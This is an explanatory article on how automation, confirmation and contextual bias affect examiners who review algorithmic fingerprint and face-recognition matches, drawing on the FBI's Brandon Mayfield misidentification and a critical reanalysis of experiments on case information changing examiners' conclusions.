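# Automation and confirmation bias when investigators rely on algorithmic matches

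## How a database search becomes an identification, and where bias enters

Police forces and crime laboratories keep databases of fingerprints, face photographs and DNA profiles, and use software to search them for the source of evidence from a crime. The software usually returns the entries most like the evidence, and a person decides whether any of them comes from the same source. Automation bias and confirmation bias can distort that decision. Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves, or failing to look for what the machine missed. Confirmation bias means seeking, seeing or weighing evidence in favour of what one already believes. Automation bias can lead an examiner to believe that a candidate returned by the search is the source, and confirmation bias can then make the examiner less likely to revise that belief.

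Fingerprint examiners have had particular reason to worry about this since 2004, when the FBI wrongly identified Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, after a database search.

### One search from start to finish

*Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) describes the usual course of a fingerprint search. It begins with a latent print, a fingerprint left at a scene, which is usually partial and unclear. An examiner decides whether it is good enough to search. If the police already have a suspect with prints on file, the examiner may first compare those with the latent print by hand, and turns to the database only if that comparison excludes the suspect or leads to no opinion.

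An automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) runs the search. The software, the examiner or both mark the latent print's minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits in two, to produce a map of the points and the distances between them. A full rolled fingerprint can contain 40 to 100 minutiae, but a latent print often shows far fewer. AFIS compares this map with those of its reference prints, taken from known people, and ranks the closest in a candidate list. Each candidate has a similarity score, which is the software's measure of how alike the two prints are, not the probability that they came from the same source.

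An examiner then compares the top candidates, typically 10 to 20, by eye and records a hit or no hit. If there is no hit, examiners often encode the print differently and search again. If there is a hit, a colleague verifies the conclusion and the laboratory reports it to a detective, who decides what to do about the person named.

Face searches follow the same steps. The investigator submits a probe image, a photograph of the unknown person, for comparison with a gallery of known faces. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software turns each face into a template, a mathematical summary of its features, and scores the similarity between templates. Operators can set a threshold, and the software treats any pair that scores above it as a match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more true ones. DNA laboratories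 search DNA profiles, and analysts exercise much of their discretion when interpreting samples that contain several people's DNA.

For the human part of fingerprint work, most examiners follow ACE-V (analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification). *Latent Print Examination and Human Factors* (2012), by an expert group convened by the US standards institute NIST, describes the stages. In analysis, the examiner studies the latent print's ridge flow, minutiae, finer details such as pores, and any distortion from pressure or surface, and judges whether the print is fit for comparison. In comparison, the examiner looks for agreement and disagreement between the latent print and a reference print. In evaluation, the examiner decides between identification, exclusion and inconclusive. In verification, a second examiner reviews the result, knowing the first conclusion in some laboratories but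 not in others.

ACE-V sets the order of work but not how much agreement is enough. Some examiners require eight or twelve matching features, while others set no number. Some exclude a candidate over one difference they cannot explain, while others discount differences if there are many similarities. The NIST group rightly points out that a subjective judgment can still be good; for example, most people can tell by hand which of two books is heavier if the difference is large. But without a fixed standard, other things can influence the judgment, especially when the print is poor.

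### Four biases in one case

Research on automation bias developed around aircraft cockpits. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on a series of experiments, distinguishes omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, from commission errors, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice without checking it or despite contrary evidence. In one experiment, 80 students did a simulated flight task with 100 events to respond to. Half of them had an automated aid that prompted them, and were told that the aid could be wrong but the gauges never were. The aid gave no prompt for six events, and the students using it missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students who had only the gauges. For another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the other instruments contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of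 these instructions.

The students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Overall, they responded correctly to about 89 events with the aid and 84 without it. This matters for forensic work because people can rely too much on an aid even when they underestimate its accuracy, and the aid can still improve their overall performance.

The students in Skitka's study handled a joystick and four gauges at once, which is unlike an examiner's work at a desk. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists who work with software advice, notes that most research links automation bias to multitasking, but that it has also appeared in single tasks, perhaps because checking the machine's answer is hard work. Comparing a smudged fingerprint with a close candidate is hard in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the size of the effect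 seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is, which is a reason not to apply Skitka's figures to a crime laboratory.

The other biases can occur without automation. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Cognitive Bias Effects Relevant to Forensic Science Examinations* (2020), official guidance for England and Wales, describes confirmation bias as testing an idea by looking for evidence that fits it rather than evidence that might conflict with it. Contextual bias is the influence of irrelevant background information on a judgment, such as a scientist's knowledge that the suspect has confessed. Anchoring is relying too heavily on an early piece of information, so that later judgments stay too close to it.

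An invented case shows how these differ. A burglar leaves a smudged print on a window frame. His reference print is in the database, but the smudge lowers its score, and the search ranks it fourth. The top-ranked print has a clearly higher score and belongs to Adam, who has never been near the house.

- **Automation bias.** The examiner notices a ridge ending in the latent print that Adam's print lacks, and leans towards excluding him. Then she looks at the score and drops the objection. That is a commission error. If she also gives the fourth candidate only a glance because the software ranked him low, she adds an omission error.
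- **Contextual bias.** The screen shows that Adam has two convictions for burglary. A detective has good reason to care about this, but it has no bearing on whether the ridges agree. She settles for less agreement than she would have asked of a man with no record.
- **Confirmation bias.** By now she thinks that the print is Adam's. She goes looking for more points of agreement, finds a few in the murky area, and puts the differences down to smudging.
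- **Anchoring.** On her first pass she counted ten matching points. A careful recount supports six, but she starts from the ten and talks herself down only to eight.

One way to tell these biases apart is to ask what information would have to be hidden to prevent the error. Hiding the score and rank would remove the automation bias, and hiding the criminal record would remove the contextual bias. Confirmation bias would remain even after both changes, because the examiner's own first impression would be enough to cause it. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a stricter test for automation bias, which counts only cases in which a person gave up a correct answer after seeing incorrect output from the machine. The examiner's dropped objection would meet that test, but her glance at the fourth candidate would not.

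In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) gave volunteers two face searches. They randomly assigned match scores to the candidates in one search and biographical details to the candidates in the other. Because the labels were random, any tendency to favour candidates with a high score or a criminal past had to come from the label rather than the face.

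In casework, these biases usually occur together. The examiner forms an initial belief from Adam's score, finds it easier to accept because of his record, and then reinforces it herself. The categories also overlap, since a score she sees before anything else is both machine advice and an anchor. Identifying where the unwanted information entered is more useful for preventing errors than naming the bias.

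### Why a large database produces look-alikes

Adam is on the list because his print resembles the burglar's, and a larger database contains more people like him. Examiners call his print a close non-match, meaning that it looks very similar to the evidence but comes from a different source.

The arithmetic is easiest with a threshold. Let the false match rate be the share of non-mated pairs, pairs from two different people, that score above it. If a database has *N* entries and the false match rate is *f*, a search will on average return *N* × *f* innocent people. With 10 million entries and a false match rate of one in a million,

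10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10.

Edakoth and colleagues write that modern face recognition can keep false matches below one in a million comparisons while missing fewer than 1% of true matches, on images like those governments use. That is excellent for checking one traveller against one passport. But at a rate of one in a million, a search of 10 million faces would return ten wrong people on average. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that the list includes no innocent person is about 1 in 22,000.

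Those ten false matches appear whether or not the true source is in the database. If he is there and scores above the threshold, the list has eleven names, ten of them innocent people, and if he is not in the database, it has ten names, all innocent. The examiner cannot tell from the length of the list whether it includes him. To reduce the average to one innocent person in every ten searches, the operators would need a false match rate of one in 100 million. That requires a stricter threshold, which would miss more of the people they are looking for.

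The figure of ten is an average under test conditions. Relatives resemble each other more than strangers do. Edakoth and colleagues note that accuracy also depends on image quality and on the demographics of the people compared, so a blurred still from a security camera could give much worse results.

Many fingerprint searches have no such cut-off, and the examiner works through the top 10 or 20 candidates. Nearly everyone on that list is necessarily the wrong person, and the best wrong match looks better as the database grows. A larger database is more likely to include the true source, but that probability cannot exceed one, while the number of look-alikes has no such limit. Gibb and Riemen therefore expect close non-matches to turn up more often as databases expand, and they doubt that experience alone protects examiners from them.

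A close resemblance between a person's print and the latent print is weaker evidence when a database search produced that person as a candidate. Suppose a neighbour's tip leads the police to a man, and his print then turns out to resemble the latent print closely. That would be a striking coincidence if he were innocent. The same resemblance in an innocent candidate from a database search would be much less surprising, because the software searched millions of people's prints to find it.

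Biometric Update reported in February 2026 that an algorithm from the company Innovatrics put the right print first in 98.6% of searches on a set of 285 prints from FBI casework, or all but four. An examiner who sees results like that will reasonably learn to expect the right print at the top of the list. But the figure covers only searches in which the right print was in the database. When it is not, the top candidate is always wrong, and it appears where the examiner has learned to expect the right one.

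### Why the order of work matters

Once an examiner has seen a candidate's print, she knows which features in the latent print would match it. That knowledge can influence every later judgment she makes about the latent print, including judgments that seem to concern the latent print alone.

Distortion is the clearest example of how bias can enter. No two impressions of the same finger agree perfectly, because skin stretches and pressure varies, so examiners must allow for some disagreement. In NIST's description of the comparison stage, the examiner excludes a candidate when the prints differ more than the distortion she noted during analysis can explain. This check works only if she noted the distortion before comparing the prints, not if she first sees that Adam's print differs on the left side and then decides that the left side of the latent print must be smeared.

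The same thing can happen with features. Gibb and Riemen report that when the latent print is poor, examiners tend to work backward from the clearer reference print and find details in the latent print that may not exist. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, argues that the evidence should drive the comparison, so the examiner should study and document the latent print before seeing the suspect's. He applies the same principle to DNA, where an analyst who knows the suspect's profile may interpret a mixed sample to fit it. The Forensic Science Regulator allows examiners to revise their first analysis after seeing the reference material if they record each change and the reason for it.

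Order matters between people as well as within one examination. Dror, a cognitive scientist, distinguishes two ways bias spreads. In a *bias cascade*, the same irrelevant information passes from one stage to the next. For example, a detective tells the crime scene officer that Adam is a known burglar, the officer tells the fingerprint examiner, and she tells the colleague who verifies her work. In a *bias snowball*, each stage also adds new information. The examiner identifies Adam, and the analyst who looks at a shoe mark from the garden now knows about both the convictions and the fingerprint. If he finds a match too, the next person has three reasons to expect Adam's guilt. Later information can also influence earlier stages, as when a prosecutor with the whole file asks an examiner to reconsider an inconclusive answer.

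A bias snowball does harm partly because a court can count the same evidence twice. Dror, Morgan and colleagues, in *The Bias Snowball and the Bias Cascade Effects* (2017), give the example of a bite mark examiner who knows that DNA from the bite matched the suspect. If that knowledge sways the examiner, the court hears the DNA evidence again in the bite mark testimony. To use invented numbers, suppose the odds of Adam's guilt start at 1 to 100, and a fingerprint match and a shoe mark match each multiply them by ten. If the two results are independent, they bring the odds to even. If the shoe mark analyst found a match only because he knew about the fingerprint match, his result adds nothing and the odds should be 1 to 10, but a jury has no obvious way to notice.

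Independence also makes a chain of checks useful. If three people each miss one error in ten and work independently, one error in a thousand gets past all three. If the second and third follow the first, one in ten still does. Real laboratories presumably fall somewhere in between, but the 2017 letter relies on examples and does not estimate where.

The two patterns call for somewhat different remedies. People can stop a cascade by passing on only what the next person needs at each handover. A snowball can form even from relevant, honest and correct results, so Dror and colleagues would also keep examiners from combining lines of evidence. They would leave that to the detective, the jury or a case manager (someone who knows the case and controls what each examiner learns).

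## What went wrong in the Brandon Mayfield fingerprint case

In March 2004 the FBI Laboratory identified Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, as the source of a latent print on a bag of detonators in Spain, but the print was another man's. The Justice Department's Inspector General published a review of the case in 2006. The investigators had the examiners' markings and the fingerprints of the true source, which are often unavailable after a false identification, so they could check the FBI's reading of the print feature by feature.

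### From the bombing to the release

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, Spanish police searched a stolen van near one of the stations that day and found a blue plastic bag containing detonators. They judged two of the prints on the bag good enough to identify someone, and sent the FBI images of 14 latent prints, including these two, through Interpol.

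The first images were too coarse for a reliable search, but better ones arrived on 14 March. Terry Green, a laboratory supervisor, marked seven features on the print later known as number 17. The next day he searched three databases, one of people who had been arrested, one of people fingerprinted for reasons such as government jobs, and one of suspected terrorists. The system held the prints of more than 47 million people and returned up to 20 candidates from each search.

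Green compared the candidates on 16 March and settled on the one ranked fourth of 20 on the criminal list. He asked his unit chief, Michael Wieners, to look at the two prints side by side, and Wieners said the comparison looked good. Green declared an identification and, following normal laboratory practice, did not compare the remaining candidates. At that point he knew only an FBI number and that the reference print came from a left index finger. He then opened the record and found Mayfield's name, his Army service and a teenage arrest for car burglary, a charge the authorities had dropped.

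FBI rules required a second examiner to verify every identification. Wieners chose John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years' experience, who knew that Green had already identified the print as Mayfield's. Massey agreed on 19 March. Wieners also reviewed the result but did not do a full examination. The upper left of the latent print, which had distinct features that did not fit Mayfield, gave him "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted Green's explanation that this area came from a separate touch. Two colleagues who looked at the prints informally also noticed differences, but neither had time to finish. One thought he might have mentioned his concerns to Green in passing.

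Agents began watching Mayfield around the clock that afternoon. On 13 April the Spanish police, who by then had Mayfield's prints, reported that their own comparison was negative. Green and Wieners re-examined the prints, and by 15 April the laboratory had told the FBI's counterterrorism division that it was "absolutely confident" of the match.

Wieners met the Spanish examiners in Madrid on 21 April. The examiners had found eight points of similarity, but objected to differences in the upper left of the print and in the shape of the ridges at the bottom. Wieners offered an explanation for each difference. The FBI's representative in Madrid wrote the next day that the Spanish seemed satisfied. Two Spanish officials who were at the meeting later told the Inspector General that nobody on their side had accepted the FBI's conclusion, and that they had only agreed to look again.

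Secret searches of Mayfield's home and office found nothing tying him to the bombing, and agents found no record of him travelling abroad. They inferred that he might have travelled under a false name. When the Inspector General asked what evidence of false documents had existed when agents first drafted that claim, officials could cite only the fingerprint.

Reporters started asking about an American suspect in early May, and the FBI acted sooner than it had planned. On 6 May agents arrested Mayfield as a material witness, which allows a judge to detain someone for their testimony without a criminal charge. In the supporting affidavit, an agent swore that the laboratory considered the match a "100% identification" and that the Spanish were believed to have felt satisfied with it.

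Mayfield's lawyers challenged the fingerprint, and the judge ordered a new examination. The lawyers chose Kenneth Moses from names the FBI Laboratory had recommended. Moses, who had spent 27 years in the San Francisco police crime laboratory, testified by telephone on 19 May that the print was Mayfield's. He cited 16 corresponding minutiae and called the identification "quite difficult".

The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print came from the right middle finger of Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. They had found documents with his name on them in the ruins of a flat where suspects had blown themselves up, and they had his fingerprints on file because of an immigration violation. The second usable print on the bag matched his thumb.

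The judge released Mayfield to home detention on 20 May, although the prosecutor still maintained that the print was his. On 24 May the FBI withdrew the identification and the court dismissed the case. The laboratory declared the print to be of no value for identification and still did not accept that it was Daoud's. It reversed its position in June, when one of its examiners identified the print as Daoud's and a colleague who had never seen the prints agreed.

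### Ten shared points and five imaginary ones

Green had charted 15 features on which the latent print and Mayfield's print agreed. Other FBI examiners later used ten of the same 15 to identify Daoud. In the *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, the Inspector General therefore accepted that the two men's prints looked alike, with up to ten features in similar positions and the same number of ridges between them. This was "an extremely unusual event". In earlier reports, similar prints from different people had shared only eight or nine such points, even when someone had cropped the images to hide the differences.

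The size of the database made it more likely that a search would find a very similar print from the wrong person. The Inspector General thought careful examiners could still have avoided the error, and most of the analysis covers how the examiners in this case made the prints seem more alike than they were.

The main fault was circular reasoning, in which the examiner uses the reference print to interpret the latent print and then treats the result as evidence that the two match. For example, before the search, when Green had only the latent print, he marked the feature he numbered 4 as a ridge that splits in two. After seeing Mayfield's print, he used it to reinterpret the feature as a ridge that ends, and then counted the feature as a point of agreement. The two are easy to confuse in a blurred print because the powder or chemical that makes the print visible can fill a gap and make an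 ending look like a split. Daoud's finger has a split there, as Green had first thought.

He changed the type of three other features in the same way:

| Feature | Marked before the search | Charted as agreeing with Mayfield | On Daoud's finger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Split | Ending | Split |
| 5 | Split | Ending | Ending |
| 12 | Split | Ending | Split |
| 13 | Ending | Split | Ending |

He also moved a fifth feature by one ridge. In all, he revised five of his original seven markings to fit Mayfield's print better, and four of the five had originally been correct.

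Green's revision of Feature 5 was correct, so a ban on all revisions would be too crude. The Inspector General was concerned that Green never had to ask why his first reading was wrong. Green said he routinely ignored his earlier markings once he began a comparison.

The other five of the 15 charted features did not exist on Daoud's finger. They were blurs and breaks in the latent print, and Green had marked none of them before the search. Green had identified the type correctly for only three of the ten real features.

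The examiners also relied on details as small as pores and the edges of ridges. Wieners found one pair of tiny dots very persuasive. The dots appeared on a rolled print the Army had taken from Mayfield, but not on a flat impression of the same finger from the same day. Many other small details in the latent print did not match Mayfield's, and the examiners seem to have attributed these differences to ordinary variation between impressions.

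### Differences that each had an explanation

Larger differences were harder to ignore. The Inspector General explained in *Background for the Office of the Inspector General's Analysis of Fingerprint Issues* that the laboratory followed a "one discrepancy rule," under which a single difference that the examiner could not explain ruled out an identification. The rule did not set a standard for the explanations.

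The examiners attributed the upper left of the print to a separate touch. For that to be true, Mayfield or someone else must have touched the bag a second time, with the same pressure, and left ridges that happened to line up with those from the first touch. Two touches usually leave signs such as crossed or misaligned ridges, but the examiners could point only to a gap in the print.

Some distances between features also differed. Two features lay 1.52 millimetres apart on the latent print and 1.09 millimetres apart on Mayfield's. Green attributed such differences to the finger slipping or twisting. But one pair of features was too far apart, while another pair, lying in roughly the same direction, was too close together. The Inspector General's consultants did not think slipping or twisting could account for both.

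Each of these explanations might have been acceptable on its own. Stephen Meagher, the unit chief who later identified Daoud, found more differences that needed explaining than good-quality points of agreement. The examiners had kept no record of the differences, so they never had to consider them all together.

### The ranking and the verifiers

In June 2004 the FBI convened an international panel of fingerprint experts, who suggested that the database match's influence on Green and the verifiers' knowledge of his conclusion were further causes of the error. The Inspector General rejected the first explanation and could not determine whether the second had contributed.

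The Mayfield case is weak evidence of automation bias. The software had ranked three other people above Mayfield, and Green does not seem to have accepted whatever it suggested. He had found no match on the other two lists, and had searched at least seven other latent prints from Madrid without identifying anyone. The case is good evidence, though, of the danger of close non-matches and of confirmation bias once an examiner has found one.

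It is less clear what went wrong in verification. Massey declined to be interviewed and left no notes, while Wieners admitted that his respect for the other two had biased his review. Disagreements were rare. Wieners had run his unit since 2001, and in thousands of identifications no dispute between an examiner and a verifier had reached him. That might mean that the first examiners were careful, or that verification caught very few errors.

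The Inspector General gave weight to the fact that Moses, who had no FBI colleagues to please, made the same mistake. Moses was independent of the laboratory, but he later described the point at which his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification", which suggests that he already knew what the FBI had concluded. This seems to weaken the Inspector General's argument.

The FBI first blamed the error on a poor-quality digital image. The Inspector General's consultants rejected this explanation because an examiner could have identified Daoud from the same image.

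### Mayfield's religion

Mayfield, who is Muslim, alleged in a lawsuit that the government had singled him out because of his religion. The Inspector General considered the original identification separately from the failure to correct it.

The review of the case found that Green, Massey and Wieners did not know Mayfield's religion when they made and verified the identification. It did not appear in the records they had seen, and the FBI learned of it only after the laboratory had reported the match and agents in Portland had begun to investigate him.

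By the time of the Spanish report on 13 April, the examiners had heard that Mayfield had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute and had links to other people under investigation. Wieners conceded that if the match had been to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American washing machine advertisements, the laboratory might have re-examined it more sceptically and caught the error.

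The Inspector General concluded that the laboratory failed to reconsider the match mainly because the prints were so similar and because it had too much confidence in its own examiners, who had reaffirmed the match before finding out why the Spanish police disagreed. Mayfield's religion was not the sole or primary cause, but it "likely contributed", along with his work for a convicted terrorist and other facts from the investigation. The Inspector General did not try to estimate how much religion alone contributed.

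### What the FBI had changed by 2011

None of the examiners had broken a written rule. In the *Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses to the Fingerprint Misidentification*, the Inspector General noted that the governing standards were 11 pages long and vague and general throughout. The assessment made 18 recommendations, and a follow-up, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), found significant progress on most of them.

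The most important change was that FBI examiners now had to complete and document their analysis of a latent print before looking at any reference print, an approach related to linear sequential unmasking (LSU). In 2006 the Inspector General had suggested a looser rule for database searches, where most of the effort is unproductive. The examiner could wait until a candidate looked promising, then put that person's print aside and document the analysis of the latent print. This would have saved a lot of time, but the examiner would already have seen the print that might bias the analysis.

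New rules also required examiners to support any explanation of a difference with physical evidence. To claim a double touch, an examiner had to point to signs such as crossed or misaligned ridges, so Green's explanation of the upper left would probably have failed. Examiners also stopped testifying that they were "100% certain", although the laboratory said it had not lowered its standard for an identification.

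The FBI introduced blind verification for cases with the greatest risk of error, such as those that depend on a single latent print. The Mayfield identification would have qualified. In ordinary cases, the verifier still received the first examiner's notes and knew the conclusion and which finger to look at.

Several of the most important recommendations had not been carried out because they depended on unfinished research. The FBI still had no objective measure of how much agreement between two prints was enough to declare a match, and nobody had validated a statistical model for use in casework.

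The laboratory also kept its narrow use of "inconclusive". The Inspector General had wanted examiners to be able to give that answer when they could not decide whether a difference between two prints was real, partly because an examiner afraid of letting a terrorist go might otherwise be tempted to declare a match. In 2011 the FBI still declared the latent print in such cases not of value for identification, even if the examiner had first judged it usable.

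### What one case can show about frequency

The Mayfield case shows that experienced examiners, a verifier and an outside expert can all agree on the wrong person, but not how often this happens. Measuring the error rate would require knowing how many identifications were wrong out of a known total, and the FBI's attempt to check its earlier work was too small for that.

The FBI laboratory had made about 1,200 identifications from database searches. Examiners who did not know the original conclusions rechecked the 16 for which the laboratory had received only a digital image, and found no errors. But if one in six of the laboratory's identifications had been wrong, a random sample of 16 would still have contained no errors about 5% of the time. The sample was also not random, because the FBI chose it on the theory that image quality had caused the Mayfield error. The Inspector General recommended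 a wider check focused on suspects identified from a single latent print.

Ken Smith, a member of the international panel, reported that in 14 years on the board that investigated complaints against certified examiners, he had come across 25 to 30 false identifications, all but one of which had begun with a computer search. This supports the worry about close non-matches, but the evidence is limited because we don't know what share of all identifications came from such searches, and the board could only investigate errors that someone had noticed.

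The hardest part of dealing with mistaken fingerprint matches may be noticing them. The FBI said in 2011 that it had issued no reports containing known errors by its fingerprint examiners since the Mayfield case. But most suspects cannot count on the circumstances that exposed the Mayfield error. A second police force had the same latent print, disagreed with the FBI and then happened to find the man who had left it.

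The Inspector General started from a known error and traced it back to circular reasoning. Examiners may revise their first reading of a print just as freely in cases where they turn out to be right, so a study of one failure cannot show how much this habit raises the risk of error.

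## Experiments on whether case information changes a fingerprint examiner's conclusion

Researchers can test whether case information changes a conclusion by giving an examiner the same two prints twice and changing only what the examiner knows about the case. Itiel Dror, the cognitive scientist who described the bias snowball, did this in two studies published in 2006 with David Charlton, who supervised a British police fingerprint laboratory. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, Charlton was certain that examiners would stand by their earlier decisions and urged Dror not to waste his time.

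### Five examiners and a supposed FBI mistake

Dror, Charlton and Péron recruited five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience for *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006). The examiners agreed to be tested at some point in the next 12 months without knowing when. For each examiner, the researchers took from the archives a pair of prints that the examiner had judged to match in a real case in 2000. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

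A colleague then asked each examiner to look at the pair and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid bombing case. None of the five was familiar with Mayfield's print, so they had no reason to doubt this. They had their usual equipment and as much time as they wanted, and were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints.

One examiner repeated the identification. Three now called the prints a definite non-match, and the fourth said there was not enough information to decide.

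Despite the paper's title, nobody in this study made an erroneous identification. All four changed decisions moved away from identification. If the original decisions were right, the story about the FBI led to three false exclusions and one missed identification. The worry about database searches is mostly about the opposite error, in which an examiner is swayed towards identifying an innocent person. Dror's group had found some evidence of that in earlier experiments with university students, who were more likely to see a match when the prints came with emotional case material. The effect appeared only with ambiguous prints, however, and the students were not trained examiners.

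The Mayfield story was also unusually strong context, because the examiners heard that the FBI had already admitted the match was wrong, not just that the suspect seemed innocent. Dror and colleagues acknowledged this and called for studies with subtler information.

### Confessions and alibis

Dror and Charlton's second study used the kind of information that examiners might hear in ordinary casework. Charlton's doctoral thesis, *An Industrial Revolution for Fingerprint Science?* (2011), gives the result of every trial. Six certified examiners, each with at least five years' experience of latent prints, each judged eight pairs of prints from their own past cases, for a total of 48 decisions. Each examiner had previously identified four of the pairs and excluded the other four. Two outside experts confirmed those conclusions and rated half the pairs as difficult.

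Half of the pairs came with no case information, and the other half came with information that contradicted the examiner's earlier decision. An examiner might be told that the suspect had been in police custody at the time of the crime if the earlier decision was an identification, or that the suspect had confessed if it was an exclusion.

| Earlier decision | Case information | Changed, difficult pairs | Changed, easier pairs |
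|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Suggested innocence | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Identification | None | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Exclusion | Suggested guilt | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Exclusion | None | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Four of the six changes were from identification to exclusion, one was from identification to "cannot decide", and one was from exclusion to identification. One examiner made three of the changes, and two examiners made none.

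Examiners changed four of the 24 decisions that came with case information (16.6%), and Charlton attributed these changes to the biasing context. Later researchers often cite the result this way. Stewart and Kukucka, for instance, write that examiners changed 17% of their judgments after hearing of a confession or an alibi. But the same examiners changed two of the 24 decisions that came without case information (8.3%), so the difference is only two decisions. If the information had no effect and the six changes fell at random among the 48 decisions, four or more would land in the half with case information about one time in three.

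The result looks a little stronger for the earlier identifications alone. Examiners changed four of those decisions when they were given information suggesting innocence and one when they were not. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven in the same direction about one time in six.

None of the 12 earlier exclusions changed when the case information suggested guilt. The only change from exclusion to identification, the kind of error that could put an innocent person in prison, happened on a pair without case information. But 12 decisions are too few to rule out an effect. If a confession reversed one exclusion in ten, all 12 would still stand about 28% of the time.

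Charlton found it surprising and alarming that examiners changed their conclusions without being given case information. He suggested that they might have gained experience since their first decisions, and pointed out that no examination is entirely free of context. In this study, the head of each laboratory had told the examiners that the project was about problematic prints, which might have made them more doubtful about every pair.

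### How often examiners change their minds anyway

An examiner who reverses a decision after hearing about an alibi might have reversed it anyway. To know how much the alibi mattered, we need to know how often examiners contradict themselves when nobody is trying to influence them.

In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues tested whether examiners reach the same conclusions when they compare the same prints again. About seven months after an earlier test, 72 examiners each compared 25 of the same pairs without knowing that they were repeats. The researchers had designed the test to exclude case information. They had chosen difficult pairs and knew which ones came from the same finger. The pairs from different fingers were close non-matches from searches of an FBI database that covered more than 58 million people.

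The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions. Most changes were to inconclusive, not to the opposite conclusion. Of 265 correct identifications, examiners changed 20 to no conclusion and nine to exclusions. Of 470 correct exclusions, they changed 44 to no conclusion and none to identifications.

Difficulty made a large difference:

| Examiner's own rating of the comparison | Identifications repeated | Exclusions repeated |
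|---|---|---|
| Obvious, easy or medium | 92% | 88% |
| Difficult or very difficult | 69% | 70% |

The changes were also concentrated on certain prints. At first, the examiners had all agreed on whether to identify 257 of the 389 mated pairs, and on the retest they changed that decision on only two of these. Ulery and colleagues concluded that much of the inconsistency came from borderline prints, where the examiner has to make a yes-or-no decision about a matter of degree. Extra experience probably explains little of the inconsistency. When examiners judged twice within a test whether the same latent print was good enough for an identification, typically about a week apart, they gave the same answer 92.2% of the time, only slightly more often than over seven months (89.7%).

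These figures make the evidence from the confession and alibi study look weak. At the 2012 rates, examiners would change about 2.5 of 24 decisions with no case information. Examiners in the 2006 study changed two without it and four with it. Half of the pairs were difficult, and using the separate 2012 rates for difficult and easier comparisons raises the expected number to about five, more than they changed in either condition. The comparison is rough because examiners rated difficulty themselves in 2012, while outside experts rated it in 2006.

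One result does suggest a real effect. Examiners given information suggesting innocence changed three of 12 identifications to exclusions, compared with nine of 265 in the 2012 retest. However, one examiner made two of those three changes.

The Mayfield study holds up much better, even though it was smaller. If each examiner had a 10.9% chance of changing an identification anyway, the probability that at least four of the five would do so is

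5 × 0.109⁴ × 0.891 + 0.109⁵ ≈ 0.0006,

or about 1 in 1,550. If all five pairs were difficult and the chance of a change was 31%, the probability is still only about 1 in 29. Neither figure is exact, since the gap between the two decisions was five years rather than seven months, and the five examiners were not a random sample. But ordinary inconsistency is a poor explanation for so many changes. It seems fair to conclude that a strong enough story can change an examiner's decision, while the share of examiners it would change remains very uncertain.

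Dror and colleagues defended their small sample by imagining a study with ten times as many examiners, in which none of the additional ones changed their decisions. About 10% of examiners would still have been susceptible to context, they argued, and that would be serious enough. The 2012 retest undermines this defence. Four changes among 50 examiners would be 8%, which is less than the rate at which examiners in the retest changed their identifications without being given a misleading story.

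The researchers also defended the Mayfield study's result by noting that they compared each examiner with himself or herself, so differences between examiners could not explain it. But this comparison does not account for an examiner's own inconsistency over time. Measuring that inconsistency requires repeated decisions without the misleading information, which the study lacked.

The examiners in the 2012 retest knew they were taking a test, which might have made them more or less cautious than usual. They also could not reconsider an answer, which they can often do in casework, so they may be more consistent in practice than these figures suggest.

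### Studies in which conclusions barely moved

In a larger experiment published in 2008, Lisa Hall and Emma Player gave 70 fingerprint experts from London's Metropolitan Police the same poor-quality print on a £50 note and a set of reference prints. Half of the experts read that the case was a forgery and half that it was a murder. Pacific Standard reported that 50% of the murder group said the case had affected them emotionally, compared with 6% of the forgery group. Yet the two groups reached very similar conclusions, including similar rates of identification.

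Dror criticised the study in a letter to the journal. He argued that examiners have to believe a case is real for it to influence them fully, and he objected to in-house research that set out to defend current practice. Hall and Player replied that the examiners had not known the aim of the study, and that the type of crime had no significant effect on their final decisions.

Dror's point about belief is reasonable, but the more basic reason the two sets of results need not conflict is that an examiner can't infer from the type of crime whether a particular suspect is guilty. A murder might make some examiners keener to find a match and others more afraid of making a mistake, and the two effects could cancel out, whereas an alibi favors one answer, that the prints don't match. Hall and Player also used a single latent print and about 35 people in each group, so they could easily have missed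 a difference of ten percentage points.

In 2009, Glenn Langenburg, Christophe Champod and Pat Wertheim tested whether a colleague's earlier conclusion influences examiners at the verification stage. The examiners became more cautious but did not make more errors. Aggadi, Coon and Busey (2025) cite the experiment in *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts* as evidence that colleagues can influence how much agreement between prints an examiner requires for an identification.

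If case information leads an examiner to give more inconclusive answers, that is still an effect of context. The examiner will make fewer false identifications but will also miss more true ones. A study that counted only errors could report this as an improvement, even though the prints contained the same amount of ridge detail.

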